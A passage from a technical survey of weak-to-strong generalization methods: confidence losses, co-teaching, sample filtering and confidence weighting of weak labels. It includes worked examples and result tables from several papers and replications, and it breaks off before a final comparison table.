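The benefit depended on the gap between supervisor and student. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even with clean labels. Part of the difference between large and small students may come from the settings, since the largest students also had a higher $\alpha$. Burns and colleagues do not report results for those students at $\alpha = 0.5$.

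Students trained with the loss copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes and lost less accuracy from training too long, which supports the researchers' explanation that the loss works by reducing imitation. Selective tuning is unlikely to explain the large gain, because they tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and eight of the datasets.

But the result is specific to the language tasks. Training a chain of intermediate models worked best on chess, while fine-tuning the student on the text of the dialogues before giving it any preference labels worked best on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as a proof of concept and do not recommend it as a practical solution.

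### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried loss terms that reward confidence without computing a hardened prediction. One penalizes entropy, as soft bootstrapping does, and another rewards the squared distance of the student's probability from one half. Both helped when the researchers trained only a linear classifier on frozen activations, but they generally did worse than the main loss in full fine-tuning. Such terms gave negative results on highly unbalanced data or without the balancing step.

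The gradients may explain why. The table shows how much each term pushes the logit toward the student's current answer, before weighting.

| Student's probability of "yes" | Hardened prediction | Entropy penalty | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

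The hardened prediction has its strongest effect when the student is nearly undecided. The other two terms have almost no effect there and mainly strengthen answers the student is already fairly confident in. The main loss is therefore more effective at keeping an uncertain student on its current answer, but also riskier when the uncertainty is justified.

Another variant multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, the products are 0.27 for "yes" and 0.07 for "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.79. In preliminary experiments, this product loss consistently beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main loss. Because it needs no comparison within a batch, it might extend to tasks where the model generates text.

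The product loss preserves the student's answer only temporarily. If the student moves to 0.79, the next target is 0.62, and the one after that is 0.41, which reverses the answer. Taking the geometric mean instead of the product gave no improvement, probably because the geometric-mean target equals the student's prediction only when the student matches the supervisor. Training therefore ends at the same point as naive fine-tuning but gets there more slowly.

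### An adaptive weight for vision models

A fixed $\alpha$ gives the student's answer the same weight on every input. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, proposed setting the weight separately for each image according to the student's confidence. Their weight compares two quantities, the cross-entropy of the student's prediction against its own hard label and against the supervisor's hard label:

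$$\beta(x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)\big)+\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f_w)\big)}.$$

When the two hard labels are the same, $\beta$ is 0.5. When they differ, the formula as printed works against its stated purpose, because the student's own answer counts less as the student becomes more confident. For a student at 0.9 and a supervisor at 0.3, $\beta$ is only 0.1 and the target is 0.37, which still favors the supervisor's "no". Adding a minus sign to both exponents raises $\beta$ to 0.9 and the target to 0.93, which fits the stated purpose. The experiments may have used that version, but anyone implementing the method from the formula should check the sign.

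Guo and colleagues tested the loss on image classification. In the test closest to the weak-to-strong benchmark, they took a vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled images and trained it only on predictions from its supervisors, which were smaller convolutional networks. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Plain training on its predictions | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight | Clean labels |
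|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 |
| iNaturalist (species photographs) | 67.42 | 71.57 | 71.73 | 71.99 | 75.28 |

Plain training already has a PGR of 0.62 on ImageNet and 0.53 on iNaturalist. The adaptive weight raises these to 0.68 and 0.58, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 0.2 and 0.4 points. Both gains are far smaller than the gain with GPT-4.

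In a separate test, Guo and colleagues added simulated noise to the labels of two image datasets. Symmetric noise changed 20% of labels to another class at random, and asymmetric noise changed 40% to a related class, such as truck to automobile or cat to dog. The student network had 34 layers and the supervisor had 18. All figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and noise | Supervisor | Student without supervisor | Plain distillation | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
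|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 92.98 | 93.69 | 93.54 | 92.60 | 93.69 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 95.80 | 96.13 | 95.90 | 95.10 | 96.13 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 73.20 | 74.80 | 75.49 | 74.99 | 75.61 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 76.16 | 78.20 | 77.61 | 78.34 | 78.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive loss gained nothing over the student trained without a supervisor, and the student trained with the fixed-weight loss did worse than even its supervisor. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive loss gained 0.81 points under asymmetric noise and 0.44 under symmetric noise. But plain distillation, which trains the student on the supervisor's predictions without a confidence term, accounts for 0.69 of the 0.81 points.

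This test gives little evidence about a supervisor's errors, because the simulated noise depends at most on the class of an image and both networks were trained with a procedure already designed for noisy labels. The adaptive loss has a clearer advantage in ease of use. Results with the fixed weight fluctuated considerably when Guo and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The adaptive loss needs no $\alpha$, and its results changed less when they varied its temperature from 0.1 to 8.

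### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI's replication is the most detailed independent test of these ideas on language models. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The researchers trained all models for three epochs with LoRA and used early stopping for the student, based on its ROC AUC on held-out weak labels. For the confidence loss, they used $\alpha=0.5$ and set the threshold to the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions.

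The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 informative datasets. If the two losses were equally good and the datasets independent, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time. But this count ignores the size of the differences, so EleutherAI also ran two one-sided tests for an improvement. A paired $t$-test, which compares the average difference with its variation across datasets, gave $p=.135$. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave $p=.079$. These weaker results imply that the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse tended to have some of the larger differences. EleutherAI accordingly describes the evidence for a positive effect on a typical dataset as weak.

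The other interventions lean on the student's knowledge in different ways, and none improved results consistently.

| Intervention | How it works |
|---|---|
| Entropy loss | mixes the weak label with the student's probabilities instead of its hardened prediction |
| Confidence window | uses ordinary cross-entropy, but skips examples on which the student is already confident |
| Relabeling by the student | has the trained student label its training set again, then trains a fresh copy on the new labels; two rounds |
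| Probe predictions | fits a simple classifier to the pretrained student's activations and the weak labels, and uses it in place of the student |
| Relabeling by a probe | trains the student on the probe's predictions |
| Filtering | drops the 10% of examples on which the probe disagrees most with the weak label |

Relabeling by the student was plausible because, if the student outperforms its supervisor on the training set, its labels are better than the supervisor's. A fresh copy that imitated those labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student. The hope was that the copy would improve on them, as the first student had improved on the supervisor's labels. But the first student's remaining errors are its own, and a copy with the same pretraining may easily reproduce them.

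EleutherAI tested two kinds of probe on activations from layer 16 of 32. One was a nearest-neighbor probe, which used the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. The other was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The probes did poorly on many datasets, sometimes with extremely low PGR, and only occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. EleutherAI tried other layers, neighborhood sizes and penalties but found no combination that was clearly better.

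The researchers also tried filtering with TopoFilter, a noisy-label method that keeps examples according to how they cluster with others of the same label. On seven datasets, its first step alone removed more than 10% of the examples. None of the three filters helped reliably. A neighborhood filter can detect an isolated wrong label because the labels around it differ. But if the supervisor has mislabeled a whole group of similar questions, the neighboring labels are wrong too, and the filter is more likely to remove a rare correct label from the group.

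A pretrained model's representations may also be poorly suited to probing. Burns and colleagues found that, with clean labels, linear probes averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of their language tasks, while full fine-tuning averaged 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with clean labels, accuracy rose to 78%, because the weak fine-tuning had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. EleutherAI's probes used activations from before any weak fine-tuning, so their failure does not rule out probes on a student that has already trained on the weak labels.

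### Too small a gap, or little left to elicit

One of EleutherAI's two explanations for the negative results is that the models were too small for the confidence loss to have much effect. The researchers assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of model size, then located their own pair of models on the 2023 curves, at a point where the loss also made little difference. Under the same assumptions, their student had about 256 times its supervisor's compute, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, whereas the GPT-4 family spanned seven. The estimate is rough, but it makes the replication compatible with the original result.

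The other explanation is that naive training already elicits nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. PGR could still be below 1, because a model trained on clean labels can also learn new things from them. If that accounts for the remaining gap, a method that only makes the student rely more on its own knowledge cannot close it.

This explanation does not hold for all model sizes, since in the 2023 results the confidence loss recovered a great deal of GPT-4's performance that naive training had not. It also does not hold for every task at smaller sizes, since Wen and colleagues' AI agents recovered far more of the gap on chat preferences than standard methods did. Chat preferences may leave more to elicit than EleutherAI's question sets.

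For those question sets, the evidence does not show which explanation is right, and both could be true. A useful test would increase the student's size while keeping the datasets and supervisor fixed. If the confidence loss then began to help, the size of the gap would be the more likely reason for its weak effect at 8 billion parameters. EleutherAI cautions that its negative results may not generalize to larger models.

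### When self-correction reinforces mistakes

In a two-class task, whenever the student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions at the end of the warm-up, and the confidence loss preserves all of the student's answers. If the student is right on 140 of the 200, its accuracy is 8 points higher than its supervisor's. If it is right on only 60, its accuracy is 8 points lower, and the loss has kept 140 errors that the weak labels could have corrected.

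Preserving the student's answers is therefore better than copying the supervisor only if the student is already more accurate. This fits the slight harm to smaller students in 2023, since a student close to its supervisor in ability has less of an advantage to preserve. Naive fine-tuning is harder to beat than copying, because it also corrects some of the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss can fail to beat it even when the student is much larger than the supervisor. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that the loss left Qwen-14B at 62.2%, below both naive fine-tuning and its GPT-2 supervisor, at 64.9%.

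A student may be more accurate than its supervisor overall but have learned a common misconception about one topic on which the supervisor is right. The loss then treats the supervisor's correct labels on that topic as errors. Weighting the student's answer by its confidence makes this worse if the student is confident in the misconception.

The student may also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes during the warm-up. Its hardened predictions then repeat those mistakes, and the loss reinforces the imitation it was meant to prevent. This may be why the loss recovered so little when the weak label appeared in the prompt.

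Each round of self-correction also weakens the connection to the original labels. EleutherAI warns that after many rounds of relabeling, a student might learn whatever distinction is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task. For example, a student that should judge whether product reviews are accurate might find it easier to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. If the weak labels correlate slightly with favorability, each new set of labels could follow it more closely. The student would become more confident and consistent while agreeing less with the supervisor, which would also happen if it were correcting the supervisor's errors.

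## Co-teaching and other ways to drop suspicious examples

Sample selection trains on only some of the weakly labeled examples and doesn't change their labels, whereas the confidence loss keeps every example and changes its target. The usual method is small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest current loss on the assumption that their labels are correct. The loss on a hard label is high when the student gives that label a low probability, so the method drops the examples whose labels have the lowest probability under the student.

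The assumption that low-loss examples have correct labels comes from the order in which networks learn. Correct labels follow patterns that many examples share, and a network learns these early in training. A random wrong label fits no pattern, so the network has to memorize it separately, which takes longer. For a while, therefore, wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones.

### How co-teaching works

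A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it keeps a wrong label once, training lowers the loss on that label, which makes the network more likely to keep it again. *Co-teaching* tries to break this loop with two networks that have the same architecture but different random starting parameters. For each batch:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every example.
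2. Each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the examples that the other one picked.

In epoch $T$, each network picks a share of the batch equal to

$$R(T)=1-\tau\,\min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the estimated share of wrong labels and $T_k$ is 10 in the main experiments. If half the labels are wrong, each network picks 96 of 128 examples in epoch 5, and 64 from epoch 10 onwards. Dropping few examples at first does little harm, because the networks have not yet memorized any wrong labels. The share dropped then has to rise before memorization begins.

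The original co-teaching experiments used simulated label noise. One changed 50% of the labels at random in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training reached 48.9% accuracy, small-loss selection with one network reached 71.1%, and co-teaching reached 74.0%, so most of the gain came from selection rather than the second network. The second network helped more when 45% of the labels in each class were changed to a single other class. In that experiment, ordinary training reached 49.5%, small-loss selection 58.1%, and co-teaching 72.6%.

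These figures somewhat overstate co-teaching's advantage because they are averages over the last ten of 200 epochs. By then the ordinary network had memorized many wrong labels, and its accuracy had fallen well below its earlier peak. The researchers also gave co-teaching the true noise rate, and the results depend heavily on how many examples the method drops. On handwritten digits with 50% random errors, accuracy was 91.3% when $\tau$ equaled the noise rate, 98.6% when it was 1.25 times the noise rate and 79.4% when it was 1.5 times the noise rate. In weak-to-strong training, the noise rate is the supervisor's error rate, which a developer can't measure without clean labels.

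### The disagreement rule in co-teaching+

Two networks that keep training on examples selected by each other become more alike. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) found that the distance between the predictions of two small co-taught networks shrank steadily. Once the networks agree, exchanging examples has the same effect as each network selecting its own.

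Co-teaching+ adds a step before the selection. The two networks first discard every example on which they predict the same class. Each then picks its lowest-loss examples from the remainder and passes them to the other. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the added step raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.2% when 50% of the labels had random errors. When 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one other class, it lowered accuracy from 27.4% to 26.5%.

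In a two-class task, when two students disagree, exactly one of them predicts the hard weak label, and that student has the lower loss on it. Under the rule, each student therefore mostly passes on examples where it agrees with the supervisor and its peer does not, and the peer trains on them.

If both students have already learned one of the supervisor's errors, they agree, and the example drops out of training. Training then stops reinforcing the error but doesn't correct it. A correctly labeled example also drops out if both students predict a different label, so neither can learn from it. This would hurt weak-to-strong training, since the supervisor is sometimes right where a strong model is wrong.

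### Dropping 200 of 1,000 labels

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 200 wrong. The student drops the 20% of labels with the highest loss, which matches the supervisor's error rate. How many of the dropped labels are wrong depends on what the student has learned so far.

| What the student has learned | Wrong labels dropped | Correct labels dropped | Share of remaining labels that are wrong |
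|---|---|---|---|
| the right answers, with errors at random | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| the right answers and all the systematic errors, equally well | about 40 | about 160 | 20% |
| the majority label in each of ten clusters, three of which have a wrong majority | 80 | 120 | 15% |

If the errors are random, a student might give the true answer a probability of 0.8 on every question. Its loss is then 0.22 on each correct label and 1.61 on each wrong one, so selecting by loss drops all 200 wrong labels. If the errors are systematic and the student has learned them as well as it has learned the correct labels, it gives every weak label a probability of 0.8. Every loss is then 0.22, so the selection is random and leaves the noise rate unchanged.

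The last row again uses the ten clusters of 100 questions, with 60 wrong labels in each of three clusters and 20 spread over the other seven. In the three bad clusters, the student gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6, so its loss is 0.51 on the wrong labels and 0.92 on the correct ones. Selection first removes the 20 wrong labels in the other seven clusters, whose loss is about 3.6. It then removes all 120 correct labels in the bad clusters, followed by 60 of the wrong labels there.

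The share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 15%, but the bad clusters now contain only wrong labels, and further training will make the student more certain of them. *Co-teaching* judges selection partly by the share of correct labels among the examples kept, a measure that can be misleading in cases like this.

Soft labels complicate small-loss selection because cross-entropy against a soft label can't fall below the label's entropy. If the supervisor and student both give "yes" a probability of 0.55, the loss is 0.69. If the supervisor gives 0.99 and the student 0.55, the loss is only 0.60, so small-loss selection would drop the example on which the two models agree. Ranking examples by KL divergence avoids this. Otherwise, the selection partly filters by the supervisor's confidence, which *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) does deliberately.

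### Pretrained language models and realistic errors

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested co-teaching and three other noise-handling methods on BERT, an early pretrained language model with 110 million parameters. They injected random errors into the labels of two English datasets. For news headlines in Yorùbá and Hausa, the wrong labels came from keyword rules, such as labeling a headline "Africa" if it named an African country or capital. Such a rule resembles a very weak supervisor because its errors depend on the words in the input.

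The researchers gave co-teaching the true noise rate. They used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training, with and without co-teaching, and trained BERT to convergence for comparison. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | BERT to convergence | BERT with early stopping | Co-teaching with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 40%, random | 84.48 | 92.40 | 92.18 |
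| AG-News | 70%, random | 43.78 | 85.49 | 84.74 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 40%, random | 65.05 | 85.88 | 89.36 |
| Yorùbá headlines | 33%, keyword rules | 63.88 | 64.72 | 61.37 |
| Hausa headlines | 50%, keyword rules | 46.98 | 46.97 | 31.65 |

On random label errors, co-teaching does much better than BERT trained to convergence. Early stopping alone does slightly better than co-teaching on AG-News, but co-teaching does better on IMDB. On keyword errors, early stopping helps little and co-teaching makes results worse.

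Zhu and colleagues also directly tested the assumption behind small-loss selection. They used the losses at the stopping point to detect wrong labels and measured AUC, the probability that a random wrong label has a higher loss than a random correct one. The AUC easily exceeded 0.90 with injected errors. It was significantly lower with keyword errors, and none of the noise-handling methods raised it. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the losses contain no information about which labels are wrong, as in the second row of the 1,000-label table.

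Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, did not reproduce the very poor Hausa result. They obtained 48.11% with co-teaching on Hausa and 64.38% on Yorùbá, about the same as ordinary BERT. Their figures for ordinary BERT match numbers in the earlier paper to the second decimal, including the standard deviations, so they probably didn't rerun that baseline. The two groups used the same method and data, but their Hausa results differ by 16 points, presumably because of their settings. Neither group found a clear benefit from co-teaching.

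Agro and Aldarmaki also tried a more careful selection method, which computed each example's loss with a model that had not trained on it and removed examples above a threshold. The share of wrong labels fell only from 33% to 31% on Yorùbá and from 50% to 47% on Hausa, because the procedure removed correct labels too. On two English datasets with errors modeled on disagreements between human annotators, co-teaching scored 0.5 to 1.0 points below ordinary BERT at every noise level they tried.

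The largest of these tests used real human errors. In *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) collected 502,310 product titles from an online marketplace with 5,692 categories, where 15% of the titles were in the wrong category. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, which reached 74.9% accuracy with clean labels, 72.0% with 15% random errors and 63.7% with the real errors. The real errors therefore lowered accuracy almost four times as much as the random ones. Almost none of the methods they tried, including co-teaching, improved on the 63.7%, and co-teaching+ lowered it by 2.65 points.

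Rączkowska and colleagues also counted how often a model's prediction for a mislabeled product it had never seen matched its wrong label. This is close to measuring how often a student agrees with its supervisor's mistakes. They found that the noise-handling methods did not prevent models from predicting these wrong labels.

### The nearest weak-to-strong tests

No published work appears to test co-teaching in weak-to-strong fine-tuning. Researchers still use the method, however. For example, *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) includes it in experiments on models that combine several kinds of input.

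Co-teaching still needs to be tested on weak-to-strong benchmarks, and the test would require a different schedule because co-teaching takes ten epochs to reach its full drop rate. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned for only one or two epochs on the language tasks and reward modeling. Their student models also lost accuracy by learning patterns in the supervisor's errors, whereas co-teaching was designed to stop networks from memorizing individual labels.

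The closest method to co-teaching with weak-to-strong results is *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024), a vision method that replaces the single weak supervisor with several specialists. Liu and Alahi doubt that dropping a fixed share of high-loss examples suits this setting, because the noise rate is unknown. Existing estimates of that rate were far from what they observed, which they attribute to the assumption that models or examples are independent.

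Training starts with labels from one generalist supervisor. In each later round, all the specialists label every image, and the method uses the label closest to the student's current prediction. It then applies two checks:

- A separate copy of the student, trained for one specialist's area, has to agree with that specialist's label.
- The main student has to agree with this specialized copy.

In the experiments, agreement meant a match within the top three classes. An image that failed either check dropped out of that round.

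The supervisors were linear classifiers on top of AlexNet, and the student was a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a much stronger vision model. On ImageNet, each of eight specialists covered 125 of the 1,000 classes. The full method improved PGR by more than 15% over a single supervisor, with both hard and soft labels. On DomainNet, where six specialists covered different image styles such as sketches and paintings, PGR improved by 17% with hard labels and 14% with soft ones. Liu and Alahi don't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

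Discarding labels explains only part of this gain. Each doubling of the number of specialists raised supervision accuracy by more than 5 points when an oracle chose the right specialist, and by about two thirds as much when the student chose. The consistency checks added a further gain in every ImageNet setting.

The checks would need changes to work on the language benchmark. With only two classes, the top three always include the label, so no example would fail. A stricter check would still pass any error that the specialized copy had learned from its supervisor. Liu and Alahi tested the method only on images and leave open whether it works for language or reward modeling.

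On language models, *Trust Functions* includes a simpler baseline that keeps only the questions on which two independent weak supervisors agree. Across five multiple-choice datasets, this filter beat a random selection of weak labels by 0.1 to 2.0 points for five of eight students, but did worse by 0.9 to 1.3 points for the three largest Qwen3 students. EleutherAI's filters, which used the student's representations instead of a second model, did not help reliably either.

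### Can two students correct each other?

Co-teaching depends on two networks making different mistakes. Suppose each of two students has learned 120 of the supervisor's 200 errors and rejects the other 80. If they learned errors independently, they share about 72 and at least one student rejects the remaining 128, so each can keep some wrong labels away from the other. If both learned the same 120 errors, the second student detects no errors that the first one misses, and the method only doubles the training compute.

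The networks in the original experiments started from different random parameters and still converged toward each other. Two students fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint start much closer together, differing only in details such as a new output layer and the order of the training data. They also share a representation, so an error pattern that is easy for one student to learn is probably easy for the other.

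Agro and Aldarmaki's ensembles give some indirect evidence. Averaging several BERT models with different starting points and training settings raised accuracy on Yorùbá by 2.6 points, so the models must have made somewhat different mistakes. On Hausa it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. An ensemble of differently trained models did better on both datasets, but one of its methods, CETA, beat the ensemble by itself, so the improvement may not come from diversity.

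CETA puts two deliberately different classifiers on one shared encoder and trains them only on examples where they agree. It beat ordinary BERT by 2.3 points on Hausa and 3.4 on Yorùbá, so two classifiers can still differ in useful ways when they share an encoder. But CETA did worse than ordinary BERT on label errors modeled on human disagreement.

Giving the students different halves of the weak labels would help mainly against random errors. If the supervisor mislabels a whole cluster of questions, both halves will contain the same error. Students from different model families are more likely to disagree on such questions, although Goel and colleagues found that even models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate.

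In the worst case for co-teaching, the two students agree on almost every question from early in training, so neither can screen the other's examples. A developer can detect this without clean labels by tracking how often the students give the same answer. If they often disagree, exchanging examples could help, but the developer needs clean labels to find out whether the disagreements fall on the supervisor's mistakes.

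## Weighting or filtering labels by how reliable they look

Small-loss selection ranks weak labels by the student's own loss. Labels can also be ranked by a separate estimate of how likely each one is to be right, which may come from the supervisor's confidence, from the consistency of its answers, or from a classifier trained on clean labels. Training then uses the estimate as a weight $w_i$ on each example's loss:

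$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the weak label. Filtering allows only the weights 0 and 1, while weighting allows values in between. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the correct labels have an average weight of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.4, the wrong labels carry 11% of the total weight instead of 20%.

### What filtering costs

Filtering leaves the student with fewer examples. In a two-class task, random errors at rate $h$ shrink the gap between two classifiers by a factor of $1-2h$, so detecting the gap takes about $1/(1-2h)^2$ times as many examples. This makes $n$ labels with accuracy $a = 1-h$ about as useful as $n(2a-1)^2$ clean ones. The table shows how accurate a filtered subset must be to match the full set.

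| Accuracy of 1,000 weak labels | Equivalent number of clean labels | Accuracy needed if 200 remain | Accuracy needed if 100 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 72% | 82% |
| 70% | 160 | 95% | cannot match |
| 80% | 360 | cannot match | cannot match |

Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. On both the language tasks and chess, this helped when the weak labels were very bad, for example 60% accurate, and stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. The calculation assumes random errors and two classes, so it only partly explains their result.

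The examples left after filtering also tend to be easier, which can hurt the student even if every label is correct. Burns and colleagues tested this with clean labels by rating each language example by the smallest model that consistently got it right, then training students on equally large sets that differed in maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, although large models trained on easy ones often did well. In chess, students trained only on easy puzzles improved on the average puzzle, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

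### Weighting by the supervisor's confidence

Suppose label $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being right, errors are independent, and the student gives each label a weight $w_i$. The signal is then proportional to $\sum_i w_i(2p_i-1)$ and the noise is about $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is highest when $w_i$ is proportional to $2p_i-1$. If half of 1,000 labels are 60% likely to be right and the other half are 90% likely, the set is equivalent to about 250 clean labels with equal weights, 320 if the student trains only on the better half, and 340 with the best weights.

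Ordinary fine-tuning on soft labels already has an effect similar to confidence weighting. When the student predicts 0.5, the pull of a soft label is $p_i-\tfrac12$, which is half of $2p_i-1$. Weighting soft labels by confidence therefore counts the confidence twice, so the weighting has more to add when labels are hard.

Preference training often uses hard labels. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a chat model learns from pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely, without a separate reward model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained supervisors with at most 0.5 billion parameters on a portion of the human preference labels and used them to label the remaining pairs. If $\Delta$ is the difference between a supervisor's scores for the two replies and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, each pair's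 loss has the weight

$$C=2\big(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\big).$$

This weight equals $2p-1$, where $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ is the supervisor's probability that its preferred reply is better. A preference held with 55% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one held with 95% confidence gets 0.9.

On HH-RLHF, with filtering alone, students trained on the most confident 30% of the weak labels did better than students trained on all the weak labels or on human labels. With the weighted loss, supervisors trained on 20% of the human labels produced a better model than standard DPO did with all the human labels.

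Afzali and colleagues measured success by how often a separate reward model scored the trained student's reply above the reply of the same student before preference training. That earlier version had already been fine-tuned on the preferred replies, which the supervisor chose in one condition and humans chose in the other, so the two conditions may have different baselines. The paper also reports single runs, so the comparison with human labels needs replication.

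### When a calibrated supervisor is confidently wrong

Because calibration holds only on average, filtering by confidence can remove the very labels that would have outweighed a confident error.

Suppose a supervisor answers 500 questions with 90% confidence and gets 50 wrong, and answers another 500 with 60% confidence and gets 200 wrong. All 50 confident errors are on one topic, where every question has the same right answer. The supervisor answers 60 other questions on this topic correctly, but with only 60% confidence. With hard labels, 60 of the topic's 110 labels are right, so a student that learns the majority answer gets the topic's questions right.

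Keeping only the confident half of the labels raises overall label accuracy from 75% to 90%, but all 50 labels left on this topic are wrong, so the student now learns the wrong answer. Soft labels have the same weakness even without filtering, because their average probability for the right answer on this topic is only 0.37.

### Asking the supervisor the same question several times

A supervisor's consistency is another sign of reliability. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked the supervisor several versions of each question. They reordered the answer choices in multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rephrase mathematics problems.

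If a share $p_k$ of the responses gives answer $k$, the uncertainty of the question is the entropy $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. Filtering keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. Reweighting keeps all questions and gives each answer the weight

$$\frac{e^{p_k/0.2}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/0.2}},$$

where the sum covers the distinct answers to that question. With five responses, the scores look like this:

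| Five responses | Entropy | Weight of the most common answer | Weight of the least common answer | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all the same | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| four of one, one of another | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| two, two and one | 1.05 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| all different | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On all four datasets Guo and Yang tested, label accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose. Llama 2 7B supervised Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over these four pairs. Asking each question several times produces extra training examples, so they also ran each method on a sample the size of the original dataset.

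| Dataset | Supervisor | Naive | Filtering, original size | Filtering, all examples | Reweighting, original size | Reweighting, all examples | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 82.4 | 82.7 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 44.8 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 58.0 |
| ETHICS (commonsense morality) | 81.6 | 67.0 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 74.1 | 80.6 | 86.8 |
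| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 11.3 |

With all examples, each method beat naive fine-tuning in 14 of the 16 combinations of model pair and dataset. The largest gain was about 14 points on ETHICS, where naive fine-tuning had left the students far below their supervisors and filtering only brought them back to about the supervisors' level.

The extra examples account for part of the improvement. On HellaSwag, when the training set is kept at its original size, the gain from filtering drops from 3.6 points to 1.4 and the gain from reweighting disappears. The comparison lacks a student trained on all the varied prompts with equal weights, which would show how much the reliability scores contribute. The models are also close in size, and on two datasets Mistral 7B was more accurate than Llama 3 8B trained on clean labels.

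Asking the supervisor several versions of a question detects unstable answers, such as those that depend on the order of the choices. But a supervisor that misreads irony will probably give the same wrong answer to every version, so the entropy of its answers will be zero and the error will get full weight.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* also filters by consistency. A stricter threshold made the remaining labels more accurate but removed more questions, so a second stage tries to recover the discarded questions. The fine-tuned student labels them, and each label is kept only if it passes another uncertainty filter. This returns harder questions to the training set, but it can also reinforce errors the student learned in the first stage.

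### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* estimates the student's reliability instead of the supervisor's. A classifier called P(IK), for "probability that I know", predicts whether the student can answer a question correctly. The student trains on its own answer when the score is above 0.8 and on the weak label otherwise. The confidence loss gives the student's answer the same weight on every question.

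The classifier's training labels come from ARC, a set of science questions with known answers. The student answers each question after seeing four examples of the format. The question gets the label "know" if the answer is correct and "don't know" if it isn't. The whole student model then learns to predict these labels through an extra output layer while it learns the main task.

The method also smooths the remaining weak labels. Each new label is 90% the old label and 10% an average of the labels in the same batch, weighted toward questions with similar representations. This can reverse a label only if the supervisor's probability was between about 0.44 and 0.56.

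The paper compares the method with six others, using Qwen-14B as the student and either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. The figures are PGR in percent, and the last column gives the average over the six settings.

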